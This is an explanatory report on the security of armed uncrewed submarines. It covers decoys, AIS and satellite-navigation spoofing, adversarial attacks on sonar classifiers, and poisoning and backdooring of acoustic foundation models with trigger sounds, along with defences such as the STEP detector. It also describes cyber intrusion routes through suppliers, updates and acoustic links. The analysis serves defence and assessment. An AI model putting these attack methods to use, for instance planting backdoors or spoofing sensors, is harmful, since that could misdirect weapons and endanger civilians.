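Some of the recorded sounds came from animals. In 1995 the Swedish armed forces acknowledged that swimming mammals, probably mink, had made some of them, and a government commission's report that year also attributed some recordings to animals. Another recurring noise resembled something frying. In 1996 the navy let two civilian researchers, Magnus Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg, listen to it, and they linked it to herring releasing gas. They published measurements of the sound in 2003.

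In 2008 the Swedish Defence Research Agency concluded that a recording long treated as evidence of a submarine probably came from a chartered passenger boat. The recording dated from a major hunt in 1982, during which the navy used depth charges and mines.

Two official inquiries, a 1995 commission and one by the diplomat Rolf Ekéus published in 2001, accepted that foreign submarines had entered Swedish waters in the 1980s, contrary to the popular story that Sweden chased only fish. Neither inquiry found enough evidence to establish which country had sent them, except for the submarine that ran aground. The false contacts were harder to recognise because they occurred alongside real ones.

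The analysts had training, secret recordings and time to listen again, but replaying the noise made it more familiar without showing what produced it. If the navy had trained a classifier on those recordings with the analysts' labels, the software would have learned to label the sound of herring as submarines. It would also have passed a test on other recordings with the same wrong labels, because the test would have measured whether it agreed with the analysts.

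### What navies may do better

Navies can reply that they have better equipment and data than university researchers. They use arrays instead of single hydrophones, and they have recordings of their own and their allies' warships, intelligence about adversaries' ships, and analysts who can question a label. These advantages help most with ships that a navy has recorded many times.

More recordings of the ordinary kind would not be enough, though. Hashemi and colleagues' best network was 66.5 per cent accurate with 3,175 ships. If each doubling of the number of ships kept adding about 2.5 points, reaching 95 per cent would take more than 11 further doublings, or over eight million ships, far more than exist. There is no reason to expect the trend to hold that far, but the calculation suggests that a much better naval system would need better sensors, longer listening or better methods, as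 well as a larger archive.

Public evidence can't show whether navies have such a system. The research agency DARPA funded UniqueShip under a programme called Maritime Acoustic Recognition & Identification with Novel Algorithms, which suggests that it considers the problem worth further research. This is only weak evidence that the problem remains unsolved, because agencies also fund improvements to things that already work.

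How automatic recognition compares with human analysts is equally uncertain. Rogoyski and James preferred human judgement in 1993, but Tyagi compared automated methods only with each other. The Swedish case shows that experts can be wrong for years, but also that people can consult a biologist and change their minds, which a vehicle out of contact with its base can't do.

A navy could address some of these doubts without publishing acoustic signatures. It could report how many ships its test included, how many of those ships were also in the software's training data, how often the software rejected ship types missing from its list, and what share of its "95% warship" labels were correct in waters not covered by that data. No navy is publicly known to have released such figures for an armed uncrewed submarine.

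## Deceiving the sensors and the classifier

An adversary can deliberately cause the same mistakes that automatic recognition can make by accident. Most of this deception leaves the submarine's computers untouched, though people often call all of it "hacking". The table separates four kinds of deception by what the adversary needs.

| Deception | What the adversary must know or reach | Does anyone enter the submarine's computers? |
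|---|---|---|
| Disguise or decoy | Roughly what the sensor responds to, and a place in the water within its hearing | No |
| Spoofed signal | The format of a radio signal, and a clear path to an antenna above the surface | No, the false data arrive through the normal receiver |
| Adversarial example | How the classifier works, or how a similar one does, and a way to change its input | Only if the adversary alters a data file instead of playing a sound into the water |
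| Poisoned or backdoored model | The training data, or a model that the developer will reuse | Not at sea, because the navy installs the altered model itself |

Decoys and spoofed signals feed false information to sensors that are working as designed, so an inspection of the vehicle's software would find nothing wrong. A poisoned model is a compromise because someone has altered part of the system, even if the adversary never comes near the submarine.

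### Decoys and disguise

An acoustic decoy makes a sound that a listener mistakes for a vessel. In 1943 Allied escorts began using one called Foxer, a set of metal pipes towed behind the ship, against the German T5 torpedo. The pipes made more noise than the propellers, so the torpedo steered towards them. Foxer's designers needed to know little about the torpedo except that it homed in on loud noise. Foxer also drowned out the escort's own sonar, and submarines could hear it from far away.

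Later decoys imitated a type of vessel. The US Navy's Mobile Submarine Simulator, developed in the 1970s, left the submarine through a torpedo tube and played submarine sounds as it travelled. Such a decoy could draw an armed XLUUV away from a real target or make it waste a torpedo. An XLUUV that carried only one torpedo, as Excalibur did in its trial, would then be unarmed.

A decoy can be much quieter than the ship it imitates if it is closer. With spherical spreading, a 130 dB source 1 kilometre away sounds as loud as a 150 dB ship at 10 kilometres. But if the vehicle works out the range by turning, it can calculate how loud the source is, and 130 dB would be suspiciously quiet for a large merchant ship. Small decoys also have trouble producing very low tones, because a 10 hertz wave is 150 metres long. But missing low tones are only weak evidence of a decoy, because background noise can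 hide a real ship's low tones.

The most dangerous place for a decoy may be next to a civilian ship. At 18 kilometres, a sonar beam 6 degrees wide covers a strip almost 2 kilometres across. If a decoy played the sound of a frigate while both it and a civilian ship were in that strip, the vehicle would receive both in the same beam and could treat them as one contact. A torpedo aimed at the supposed frigate might then hit the civilian ship.

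Warships can also disguise themselves without a decoy, for instance by turning off their military radars and following a shipping lane at a merchant ship's usual speed. The law of naval warfare has long allowed a warship to fly a false flag until it attacks.

### False identities on AIS

AIS has no built-in way to verify who sent a message, so a receiver accepts any broadcast in the right format. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024), an overview for a US defence information centre, lists false AIS identities among the ways to misrepresent a vessel's identity, location or intentions.

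In June 2021, faked AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, a researcher who studies ship-tracking data, later found false tracks for almost 100 naval vessels. The false messages only had to reach a network that collects AIS data, so nobody had to break into the ships' computers.

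A ship could easily overturn the probabilities calculated earlier by broadcasting a false identity. If an enemy frigate triggered the classifier's alarm and then broadcast the name of a cargo ship, the software's estimated probability that the frigate was a warship would fall from 79 to 4 per cent, even though its sound had not changed.

Jamming AIS would endanger civilians. If an adversary jammed it around a merchant ship that had triggered a false alarm, the ship would appear not to be transmitting, and the estimate would rise from 4 to 79 per cent. Designers could reduce this risk by having the software ignore a missing AIS signal when many ships disappear from AIS at once.

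Sonar can expose some false AIS broadcasts. Suppose a vehicle hears a ship 20 kilometres away, and an AIS message places that ship 5 kilometres to one side of its true position. The two bearings differ by about 14 degrees, far more than a typical sonar error of 1 degree. Comparing bearings fails if the false position lies on the same bearing at a different distance. It also fails against the simplest disguise, in which a ship broadcasts its true position under a false name.

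### False positions for a surfaced vehicle

Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so nobody can spoof them until the vehicle raises an antenna to correct its estimated position. The signals are extremely weak when they reach the surface, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Jamming drowns them out, and the receiver usually reports that it has no position. If an attacker instead spoofs the signals by replacing them with false ones, the receiver reports a wrong position as if it were correct.

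In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas demonstrated spoofing on a yacht in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission. They gradually shifted the position its receiver calculated, without setting off any alarm. The yacht appeared to be drifting off course, so the crew changed its heading, which actually took it off course.

Interference with satellite navigation is now common in some seas. In March 2025 the United Nations agencies for shipping, aviation and telecommunications issued a joint warning about the increase in jamming and spoofing. During the fighting between Israel and Iran that June, the maritime data company Windward estimated that interference affected nearly 1,000 ships a day in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. The estimate does not show how many of these ships received a convincing false position rather than no position.

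A false position could cause a vehicle to break a rule that limits where it may attack. Suppose neutral waters extend 22 kilometres from a coast, and the navy adds a margin by allowing attacks only on ships more than 30 kilometres out. The vehicle surfaces 24 kilometres from the coast, where false signals place it 12 kilometres farther out. It then dives and detects a ship 4 kilometres closer to the coast. The vehicle would calculate that the ship is 32 kilometres out and may be attacked, when the ship is actually 20 kilometres out, in neutral waters.

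| | True distance from the coast | Distance the software calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 24 km | 36 km |
| Contact | 20 km, in neutral waters | 32 km, where attacks are allowed |

The software applies the rule correctly and still permits an unlawful attack. A better classifier or a more accurate range would not help, because the vehicle calculates the contact's position from its own, which is false. The same error could defeat a rule to hold fire along the route of a ship with safe conduct. An error in the other direction would make the vehicle hold fire in an area where it was allowed to attack, which would protect the enemy's warships but not endanger civilians.

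The vehicle can compare each position it gets from satellites with its own estimate. If it expects its estimate to be wrong by at most 3 kilometres, a jump of 12 kilometres should make it reject the new position. But a jump of 2 kilometres would pass, and several such shifts could add up if the vehicle fully trusted each new position. A separate estimate that satellite signals never reset would help reveal these shifts, but it becomes less accurate with time.

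Military satellite signals use encryption that makes them much harder to forge, but an adversary can still jam them. An accurate onboard clock can reveal a sudden change in satellite time. The vehicle could also compare the depth of the seabed with a chart, but Wright notes that attackers could put false depths into electronic charts.

### What researchers have shown against sonar classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model mislabels it. Few researchers have studied this for sonar. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work on the robustness of sonar deep-learning models and found four papers on adversarial attacks and none on network verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer.

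Three of the four papers concern sonar images, which active sonar builds from echoes. In one of them, *ROSAR* (2024), Aubard, Antal and colleagues altered images of the seabed to fool software that finds objects in them, then retrained the software on the altered images, which made it at most 1.85 per cent more robust. The survey reports a larger gain, 8.9 points on a measure of detection accuracy, for a 2020 method that added noise during training. Neither result shows how well a classifier would recognise a ship from the sound of its engines and propeller.

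The fourth paper, *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), does address ship sounds. Feng and colleagues tested four neural networks on ShipsEar and DeepShip, using full knowledge of each network to calculate small changes to each spectrogram. Without an attack, the networks were more than 90 per cent accurate on ShipsEar and about 78 per cent or better on DeepShip. The strongest changes lowered accuracy to below 25 per cent on ShipsEar and below 20 per cent on DeepShip.

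A method that adjusted the changes in repeated small steps reduced the accuracy of three of the networks to nearly zero on DeepShip. Random guessing among its four ship types would be right a quarter of the time, so the changes pushed the networks towards wrong answers rather than only hiding the evidence. The networks misclassified many tankers as cargo ships, a mistake that classifiers also tend to make without an attack.

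The changes had between about a 25th and a 300th of the power of the original signal, and people could hardly see them in the spectrogram. A more compressed representation of the sound helped the networks resist weaker changes but gave little protection against the strongest. Feng and colleagues tried only to cause any wrong answer and did not test whether they could cause a chosen one, such as "frigate" for a tanker or "tanker" for a particular frigate.

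The starting accuracies are probably inflated by data leakage, because the data was split by five-second segment. The leakage makes the loss of accuracy look larger than it would be on new ships, but it does not explain why accuracy fell close to zero.

### Why real water makes the attack harder

Feng and colleagues changed the spectrograms directly instead of playing sound through water. An adversary could do the same to a submarine only after gaining access to its data. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024) call this logical access in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*. An adversary with what they call physical access can change only the sensor's surroundings. Their paper, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, is not included in the survey's count of four.

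Bassett and colleagues simulated a submarine trying to evade a detector using a separate sound source. The submarine was about 79 metres from the detector, and the source was on the straight line between them, about 8 metres from the submarine. They calculated what sound the source should emit to make a neural network miss the submarine after the sound had travelled through the simulated water. They report that this worked against several kinds of model and under various physical conditions, even though the spectrogram hardly changed.

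The result shows that such an attack may be possible even for an adversary with only physical access. But the simulation left out the surface and the seabed, so there were no echoes, and it kept the submarine and the source still. Calculating the attack also required knowing the positions of the submarine, the source and the receiver, the sound the submarine made, and how the network worked. An adversary would rarely know so much about an XLUUV on patrol, whose position is secret and which may be moving.

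Several properties of water make the attack harder at sea:

- Software can freely raise or lower any value in a file. A loudspeaker can easily add energy to a sound, but it can reduce a tone only by cancelling it with a precisely timed wave. At 1,000 hertz, a path that is wrong by 75 centimetres makes the tone stronger instead.
- Echoes, absorption and the movement of either vessel change the added sound before it arrives.
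- Waves and other ships can drown out a weak addition.
- Against an array, the source would have to be in nearly the same direction as the target.

Researchers keep their changes small so that a person would not notice them, but nobody is watching the spectrogram on an uncrewed submarine. An adversary could therefore use much louder and cruder interference, unless the submarine's software checks for unusual sounds. The adversary might also succeed just by lowering the classifier's confidence, since the submarine may not fire a torpedo at a contact with a low score.

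The public evidence is therefore stronger for a weakness in the networks than for a practical attack on a submarine. A convincing test would need moving vessels, real water, an array and a classifier whose details the attacker did not know.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An adversary can also interfere before the submarine sails by poisoning the training data, which means altering it so that a model learns something wrong. Poisoning can make the model less accurate in general, or it can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A model with a backdoor performs normally in ordinary tests.

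Several large public data sets for training ship classifiers take their labels from AIS, which exposes them to poisoning. A vessel that repeatedly broadcast a false type as it passed a hydrophone could put wrong labels into the data without anyone breaking into a computer. The effect would be greatest for rare types, such as military vessels, because a few ships supply much of the audio. This is an inference from how researchers build the data sets, and no such case is publicly known.

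A developer may also start with a model that someone else has trained. A foundation model learns general patterns from a large amount of data, and developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own task. Yun, Ronen and Sharif showed in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (October 2026) that a backdoor in such a model can survive fine-tuning.

They altered two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, so that adding a trigger sound to any recording would make the models' internal description of it nearly useless. The four triggers were a siren, a dog's bark, a flute and an oboe. They did not need the original training data or any knowledge of how developers would later use the models. They then fine-tuned the altered models for nine tasks, including transcription, recognising speakers and translation. The table shows some results for HuBERT with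 the siren.

| Task | Normal model with siren | Altered model without siren | Altered model with siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, share of words wrong | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Keyword recognition, share correct | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Speaker identification, share correct | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Emotion recognition, share correct | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |

The siren alone did little harm to the normal model, so the damage came from the backdoor and not from noise. Without the siren, the altered model was usually about as good as the normal one, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have exposed the backdoor.

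The backdoor also worked when the sound travelled through air. Yun and colleagues played 204 speech samples through one loudspeaker in a room and the siren through another. The altered model got 83 per cent of the words wrong, compared with almost 100 per cent when the researchers added the siren digitally. The normal model got 25 per cent wrong in the same room. Each loudspeaker was only one metre from the microphone.

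Testing a model with many possible trigger sounds might not reveal the backdoor. In another experiment, the trigger, a beep followed by a bark, raised the share of wrong words to 82 per cent. The share was 15 per cent or less with the bark alone, the beep alone or the bark followed by the beep.

The study did not test naval sonar or any sound in water. It is relevant because Huang and colleagues' ship classifier, described earlier, used a network first trained on human speech. Someone developing a sonar classifier in the same way could start from an altered model. It is not known whether the backdoor would survive training on ship sounds, or whether a trigger would still work after travelling through kilometres of seawater. The attack degraded the models' answers but did not let the attacker choose them, so the results do not show that a trigger could make a merchant ship register as a warship.

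### Defences against backdoors

None of the defences that Yun and colleagues tried fully worked. Removing 60 per cent of the connections most likely to carry the backdoor lowered the share of wrong words from 98 to 37 per cent with the siren, but raised it from 11 to 23 per cent without the siren. Deleting parts of each recording did not stop the attack at all.

Training the whole model for much longer worked better. With at least 80 hours of labelled speech, the share of words the model got wrong when the trigger was present fell below 20 per cent, though the training took almost 13 times as long. Neither DeepShip nor ShipsEar contains that much sound, although hours of speech and hours of ship noise are not directly comparable. A developer with one of the larger collections, or a navy's own archive, would be better able to use this defence.

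Another approach is to look for triggers while the model is in use. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, published such a method in March 2026, seven months before the new attack. STEP needs only the labels that a model returns. It changes each recording in two ways and watches whether the label changes:

- It mixes the recording with other speech. This should often change a normal label, but a strong trigger may keep the label fixed.
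- It alters the conditions, for instance by adding noise or echoes. A normal label should stay the same, but some triggers stop working and the label changes.

STEP flags recordings that behave unlike normal ones in either test. Against seven earlier backdoors in speech models, it rated a recording with a trigger as more suspicious than a normal one 97.9 per cent of the time on average. When Wang and colleagues set its two error rates to be equal, STEP missed an average of 4.5 per cent of recordings with triggers and wrongly flagged the same share of normal ones. It also caught every successful attack in a small set of 180 recordings that the researchers had played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on phones.

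Neither team tested STEP against the October attack, so it is unclear how well it would work. STEP might detect the attack, because the altered model gives almost the same answer whatever speech accompanies the siren. But the October attack only ruins the output, whereas the seven earlier backdoors produced a label the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues tested STEP on models that choose among labels or verify speakers. They leave transcription, the task in the October loudspeaker test, for later work, along with triggers designed to evade STEP.

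STEP relies on the labels of normal recordings staying the same under moderate changes in noise and echoes, but sonar ship classifiers often change their answers under such conditions, so many normal recordings would look suspicious. Triggers would also be rare. If one recording in 1,000 contained a trigger, and STEP missed 4.5 per cent of triggers and wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of normal recordings, it would raise about 47 false alarms for every trigger it caught. A vehicle could respond to each alarm by listening longer, but it could not treat an alarm as proof of an attack.

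### Whether several sensors defeat deception

A common objection to all these attacks is that an adversary would have to fool every sensor at once. If a deception fooled each of three sensors one time in ten, and the failures were independent, it would fool all three only one time in 1,000. Wright recommends combining data from different kinds of sensor for this reason, and reports that the approach was effective in his research tests at sea.

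Comparing sensors works well against a simple deception, which fools one sensor but leaves another with good evidence. A decoy can sound like a frigate, but a camera would show no frigate there. A false AIS track far from any real ship would have no matching engine noise.

Wright's examples include rain, smoke, blocked cameras and electromagnetic interference. An adversary planning a deception can instead make the false evidence agree. A warship can slow to a merchant ship's speed, switch off its military radar and broadcast a cargo ship's name. The sensors would then agree because the warship's captain controls what they all receive, and multiplying their separate error rates would make the wrong answer look almost certain.

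Sensors can also share a weakness inside or outside the vehicle.

| What they share | How one failure spreads |
|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Ships take the positions in their AIS messages from satellites, so interference can falsify both the vehicle's position and the AIS data it might use as a check |
| The vehicle's own position | Every contact shifts by the same distance, whichever sensor found it |
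| The heading sensor | Sonar, camera and radio bearings all turn by the same angle |
| AIS labels | A false ship type can enter both the classifier's training data and the live AIS picture |
| A reused foundation model | One backdoor can affect every program that developers built on it |
| Access to the surface | Below periscope depth, cameras, AIS, radar interception and satellite navigation all stop working |

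In one of Wright's experiments, interference with a ship's heading sensor made its radar picture shake and distort, although nobody had attacked the radar. On an XLUUV, a heading error of 5 degrees would misplace a contact 20 kilometres away by about 1.7 kilometres. Two sensors that both relied on that heading would make the same error, so their readings would still agree.

For an armed submarine, losing access to the surface may matter most. While it stays deep, it has only sound and the information it brought with it, so it has little to check a false sound against. Raising a mast gives it other evidence but exposes it to spoofing and discovery. An adversary could use a decoy to lure it up for a closer look.

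Designers can make sensors more independent by giving them separate navigation references and training their classifiers on labels from different sources. They can also require positive evidence for an attack, such as a clear picture of a warship, instead of treating a missing AIS signal as sufficient. The vehicle should hold fire when its sensors disagree. This rule protects civilians, but it also gives an enemy warship an easy defence, since it only has to create enough doubt, not pass for a merchant ship.

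## How an intruder could get into the system

In a compromise, someone gains unauthorised access to part of the submarine's system or alters it, whereas a decoy or a false AIS message can fool the submarine without anyone touching its computers. An intruder might, for example, delete a hospital ship from the stored list of protected ships. Comparing several sensors may not reveal the deletion, because the false information is inside the software that does the comparing.

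Most compromises would fall short of takeover, in which an intruder directs the vehicle or its weapon. An intruder who copied the mission plan would learn where to look for the submarine without changing anything on board, and one who damaged a file in port might only delay its departure.

### The parts an intruder could reach

The vehicle depends on equipment and organisations on land, and an intruder could start with any of them.

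| Part | What it includes | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Navigation, sonar, classifier and the network that connects them | One altered device may be able to reach the others |
| Weapon | Guidance electronics and a data connection to the vehicle | It acts on settings from the vehicle's computers |
| Shore control centre | Mission plans, operators' accounts and received data | Ordinary office faults, such as weak passwords |
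| Communication links | Satellite, mobile, Wi-Fi and acoustic | The receiver may not be able to verify the sender |
| Maintenance equipment | Laptops, test sets and storage devices | It moves between vehicles and networks |
| Software suppliers | Source code and updates | The navy may install an altered update itself |
| Model-training pipeline | Recordings, labels and reused models | Poisoned data or a backdoor can end up in the classifier |

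The most detailed public study of such a system, *Threat Analysis for Novel Underwater Vehicles* (Nies, Wolsing and Bauer, 2024), examines the Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), an unarmed civilian XLUUV designed in Germany for offshore work. A ring-shaped network connects all of MUM's modules, so messages can still get through if one connection breaks. But the ring also links the manufacturer's modules directly to payload modules that customers supply and the manufacturer does not control.

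An armed vehicle would probably have a similar weak point, because its weapon is a payload from another supplier. In the Excalibur trial, a British vehicle exchanged data with an American torpedo. There is no public information on how well the two navies separated that connection from the rest of the vehicle's network.

### One mission, from dock to return

An intruder could compromise an armed XLUUV months before it leaves on a 30-day patrol, while suppliers are writing its software and developers are training its classifier. The navy itself could then install whatever the intruder added.

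In port, technicians connect their equipment, load updates and the mission plan, and fit the weapon. During this work, nearly every part of the system is connected to another part, and many people have a legitimate reason to be near the vehicle. The vehicle may also use radio links as it leaves port on the surface. Nies and colleagues expect MUM to use Wi-Fi at short range, mobile networks at medium range and satellites farther out.

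Once the vehicle dives, radio signals can hardly reach it, and the remaining acoustic link is too slow to deliver much software. The table shows how long a 10-megabyte program (80 million bits) would take to send.

| Connection | Data rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cable in port | 1 billion bits per second | 0.08 seconds |
| Satellite | 1 million bits per second | 80 seconds |
| Faster acoustic link | 1,000 bits per second | 22 hours |
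| Slow acoustic link | 80 bits per second | 11.6 days |

A false order to change course could be much shorter than a program, so acoustic messages still need protection.

If the vehicle raises an antenna for 10 minutes twice a day, it is within reach of radio for 10 of the patrol's 720 hours, or 1.4 per cent. Malicious software installed in port would also run during the other 98.6 per cent. Nies and colleagues point out that an attack on an XLUUV could go undetected for a long time because its owners cannot monitor it closely while it is submerged. The owners also cannot send a large repair to a submerged vehicle.

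Malicious software has reached other systems that were not connected to the internet. Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers were offline. It probably arrived on a removable drive.

After a patrol, technicians copy recordings and logs from the vehicle to computers on shore, and malware could travel with them. In a 2023 commentary in Marine Technology Magazine, the defence analyst David Strachan warns that an infected vehicle could also pass malware to a crewed submarine that takes it aboard. If the navy retrains its classifier on the vehicle's recordings, altered recordings could affect the classifier's next version.

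### The security analysis of an XLUUV

Nies and colleagues worked on MUM's security as part of the project that is developing it. Their analysis had five steps:

1. They mapped the vehicle, its control centre and the links between them.
2. They profiled likely attackers by skill, resources and motive.
3. They combined the map and the profiles to produce a list of threats.
4. They ranked the threats by the effort an attack would take and the damage it could do.
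5. They checked which components the most important threats would affect.

One of their examples is a manipulated mission plan. They drew it as a tree that splits first by whether the change happens before or during the mission, then by who makes it. An insider already has access, while an outsider must first gain it physically or through a network. MUM's designers expect operators to change plans during a voyage, so a malicious change might not look unusual. On an armed vehicle, the plan would presumably also contain the areas where attacks are allowed, so changing it could do much more harm than sending the vehicle to the wrong place.

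The study identifies eight priority threats, of which Nies and colleagues consider four the most relevant.

| Threat | Part affected | Among the four most relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised component or outside software from the supply chain | Whole system | No |
| Malware in the guidance and control system | Vehicle | Yes |
| Malware in the control centre | Mission plans and navigation | No |
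| Altered device in one of the manufacturer's modules | Vehicle's internal network | Yes |
| Altered device in a payload module | Vehicle's internal network | No |
| Physical access, for instance through a communication buoy | Whole system | No |
| Attack on external communications | Wi-Fi and other links | Yes |
| Jamming or spoofing of sensors | Satellite navigation and AIS | Yes |

Jamming and spoofing count as deception in the terms used here, so only three of the four are ways of compromising the system.

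The researchers based the ranking on their own judgement. They did not try to break into a vehicle, and MUM's design was still unfinished, so they could describe attacks only in general terms. They also compared the threats for a civilian vehicle, whose likely attackers were insiders, competitors, criminals, political activists and people who cause damage by accident. They assigned the highest level to insiders and competitors on an industrial protection scale of 1 to 4.

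An armed XLUUV would also have to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services. Nies and colleagues expect that including states as attackers would strengthen their ranking, but they did not score states. It seems just as likely that supply-chain attacks would rank higher, because a state can spend years placing an altered component and may care more about one military vehicle than a criminal would.

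The researchers' list of critical components probably transfers to other systems better than their ranking does. The list comprises the guidance and control system, the control centre, external communications, internal communications and data management. Only the guidance and control system and the internal communications are solely part of the vehicle, so a navy could build a secure vehicle and still lose its mission data ashore. The researchers also found no cybersecurity requirements for uncrewed underwater vehicles in the maritime standards they reviewed, although standards for ordinary ships provide a starting point.

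### How secure acoustic links are

Anyone within range can listen to an acoustic message or transmit a false one. NATO published its JANUS standard to let equipment from different makers communicate, so an adversary knows the format too. A basic JANUS packet contains 64 bits, including 34 for the user's data and 8 that help the receiver detect transmission errors, such as damage from noise. These 8 bits don't prevent forgery, because anyone can calculate the correct values for a false message. The basic packet has no encryption or proof of origin, although users can add them.

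The researchers Diamant, Casari and Tomasin wrote in 2019 that underwater packets rarely include encryption because of physical and performance limits. Their assessment covers underwater networks in general, but how navies protect their own acoustic links is mostly secret.

A receiver can check a message's origin if the sender adds an authentication code, a number calculated from the message and a secret key that both sides hold. A code of 128 bits, a common length on land, would take 1.6 seconds to send at 80 bits per second, twice as long as the basic packet. A 32-bit code would take only 0.4 seconds, but an intruder could guess it with a probability of

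1 / 2³² ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion

The chance of guessing a short code would be worryingly high on a fast network, where an intruder might make millions of guesses per second. At one guess per second, however, success would take 136 years on average, so short codes are safer on the slow link than on a fast network.

A valid code does not show that a message is new. An adversary could record a genuine order to return to base and play it back a week later. Numbering the messages lets the vehicle reject old ones, provided it keeps track of the numbers when some messages fail to arrive. If several vehicles share one key, an adversary who extracts it from a captured vehicle can also send valid messages to all of them.

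Strachan also warns that a malicious underwater node could pose as a friendly one and intercept or alter the messages it relays. Diamant and colleagues proposed detecting such impostors from underwater echoes, which give each message a pattern that depends on where the sender and receiver are. An impostor might imitate the right pattern at one receiver but would struggle to do so at several, so a group of trusted receivers can check for one by comparing the patterns they receive. A single XLUUV on patrol would usually have no such group nearby.

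An adversary can also block a link without breaking its encryption. Suppose a friendly transmitter 10 kilometres from the vehicle emits 185 dB. With spherical spreading and no absorption, its signal arrives at 105 dB. A jammer 1 kilometre from the vehicle needs to emit only 165 dB, a hundredth of the power, to arrive equally loud. But the jammer would have to be near a vehicle whose position is secret, and it would reveal its own position by transmitting.

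### Suppliers and updates

A vehicle can check a digital signature to confirm that an update came from its supplier and that nobody changed it on the way. The signature gives no protection if an intruder altered the program before the supplier signed it. This happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed an update containing a hidden way in. The intruders then went further into the networks of a much smaller number of these customers, including several US government agencies.

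Weapon makers are exposed in similar ways. Strachan mentions networks used in manufacturing, testing and maintenance, any of which could let an adversary install malware before a vehicle enters the water. An altered classifier would be especially hard to spot by inspection because it consists of millions of numbers whose individual meanings nobody knows.

A navy may know little about the software it uses, as the American Orca shows. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the Orca programme used software Boeing had already developed for an earlier vehicle, Echo Voyager, to save time. The Navy told GAO that it had no licences for data rights and no visibility into Orca's software, and that it relied on the contractor for changes.

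A buyer that cannot examine the code has to take much of its security on trust and cannot repair a fault by itself. The software may still be secure, since Boeing may have tested it thoroughly. The Navy took delivery of the first prototype in September 2025 and now plans to buy more data rights to gain more control over future development.

### What official audits have found

The best-known public evidence on weapon security is an October 2018 GAO audit. It reported that US Defense Department testers had used fairly simple tools to take control of weapon systems under development, largely without being detected. According to HSToday, this was partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO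 Reports* (2018) adds that the department had only recently made the problem a priority, despite decades of warnings.

The officials' objection could be fair in some cases, for example if the testers started with access that an enemy would not have. But the tests did not cover every programme or the full range of threats, so the auditors thought the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total.

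Many programmes still test their cybersecurity late. For its 2026 assessment, GAO examined 19 programmes on a fast-track route meant to deliver prototypes or equipment within five years. Only four had completed, or planned to complete, key cybersecurity assessments before moving to another route, compared with three of 12 a year earlier. Some of the others plan to test later than the guidance recommended, when faults are harder to fix.

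Most of the programmes the auditors reviewed also lacked a strategy for "zero trust", a set of principles under which a system verifies every user and device, even inside its own network. One reason programmes gave was that their system had no network connectivity. That can be misleading for an XLUUV, which spends most of its time disconnected but gets its software and orders from equipment that may be connected to a network.

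In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face. It judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The shortfalls were mainly due to cyberattack.

Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 per cent. The rise to 50 per cent is weak evidence of progress, because the sample is only 12 systems and the systems differ from year to year. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight.

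Both offices have incomplete information. Cyber testers were not allowed to examine some networks and subsystems, and DOT&E recommends testing the places where contractors build software and the relevant supply chains. In a separate June review, GAO (2026) found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how broadly and deeply DOT&E could oversee weapons. A fall in the number of published problems over the next few years might therefore reflect fewer checks.

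Neither office is known to have published the results of a cyber test of an armed XLUUV. Their findings are reason to expect weaknesses in a new vehicle, but they don't show which weaknesses a particular vehicle has or whether an adversary could reach them.

### Uncrewed vehicles captured at sea

An adversary can also gain access to a vehicle by capturing it. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew took an American underwater glider, a small research vehicle, from the sea off the Philippines while the US Navy ship that operated it was nearby, preparing to recover it. China returned the glider five days later. In January 2018 Yemen's Houthi movement released a video of a captured underwater vehicle that appeared to be an American REMUS 600.

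Surface vehicles are easier to find and seize. In two incidents in August and September 2022, Iranian ships seized American Saildrones, which are uncrewed sailing craft that carry cameras and other sensors. Iran released the craft after American forces intervened, but the US Navy said cameras were missing from the two seized in September.

These vehicles were all unarmed and much smaller than Excalibur. An adversary could not lift a 19-tonne submarine into a small boat, but might tow one that had lost power on the surface. The small vehicles probably contained few secrets. A navy would protect an armed submarine more carefully, but would also lose more if it were captured, including recordings of enemy and friendly ships, communication keys, the classifier and perhaps a torpedo.

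RMIT University's *Australia’s Trade and the Threat of Autonomous Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles* considers what an opponent could do with a captured vehicle. The opponent could reverse-engineer it, contaminate its data, or take control of it while making it still appear to belong to its original owner. A navy that got a vehicle back would therefore have to treat every device on board as suspect. The paper also raises the question of whether the owner could erase a vehicle's data remotely. That would require a working link, which a captor could block.

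In December 2011, Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone that looked largely intact. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the aircraft's control link and then spoofed its satellite navigation, so that it landed in Iran while calculating that it was at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

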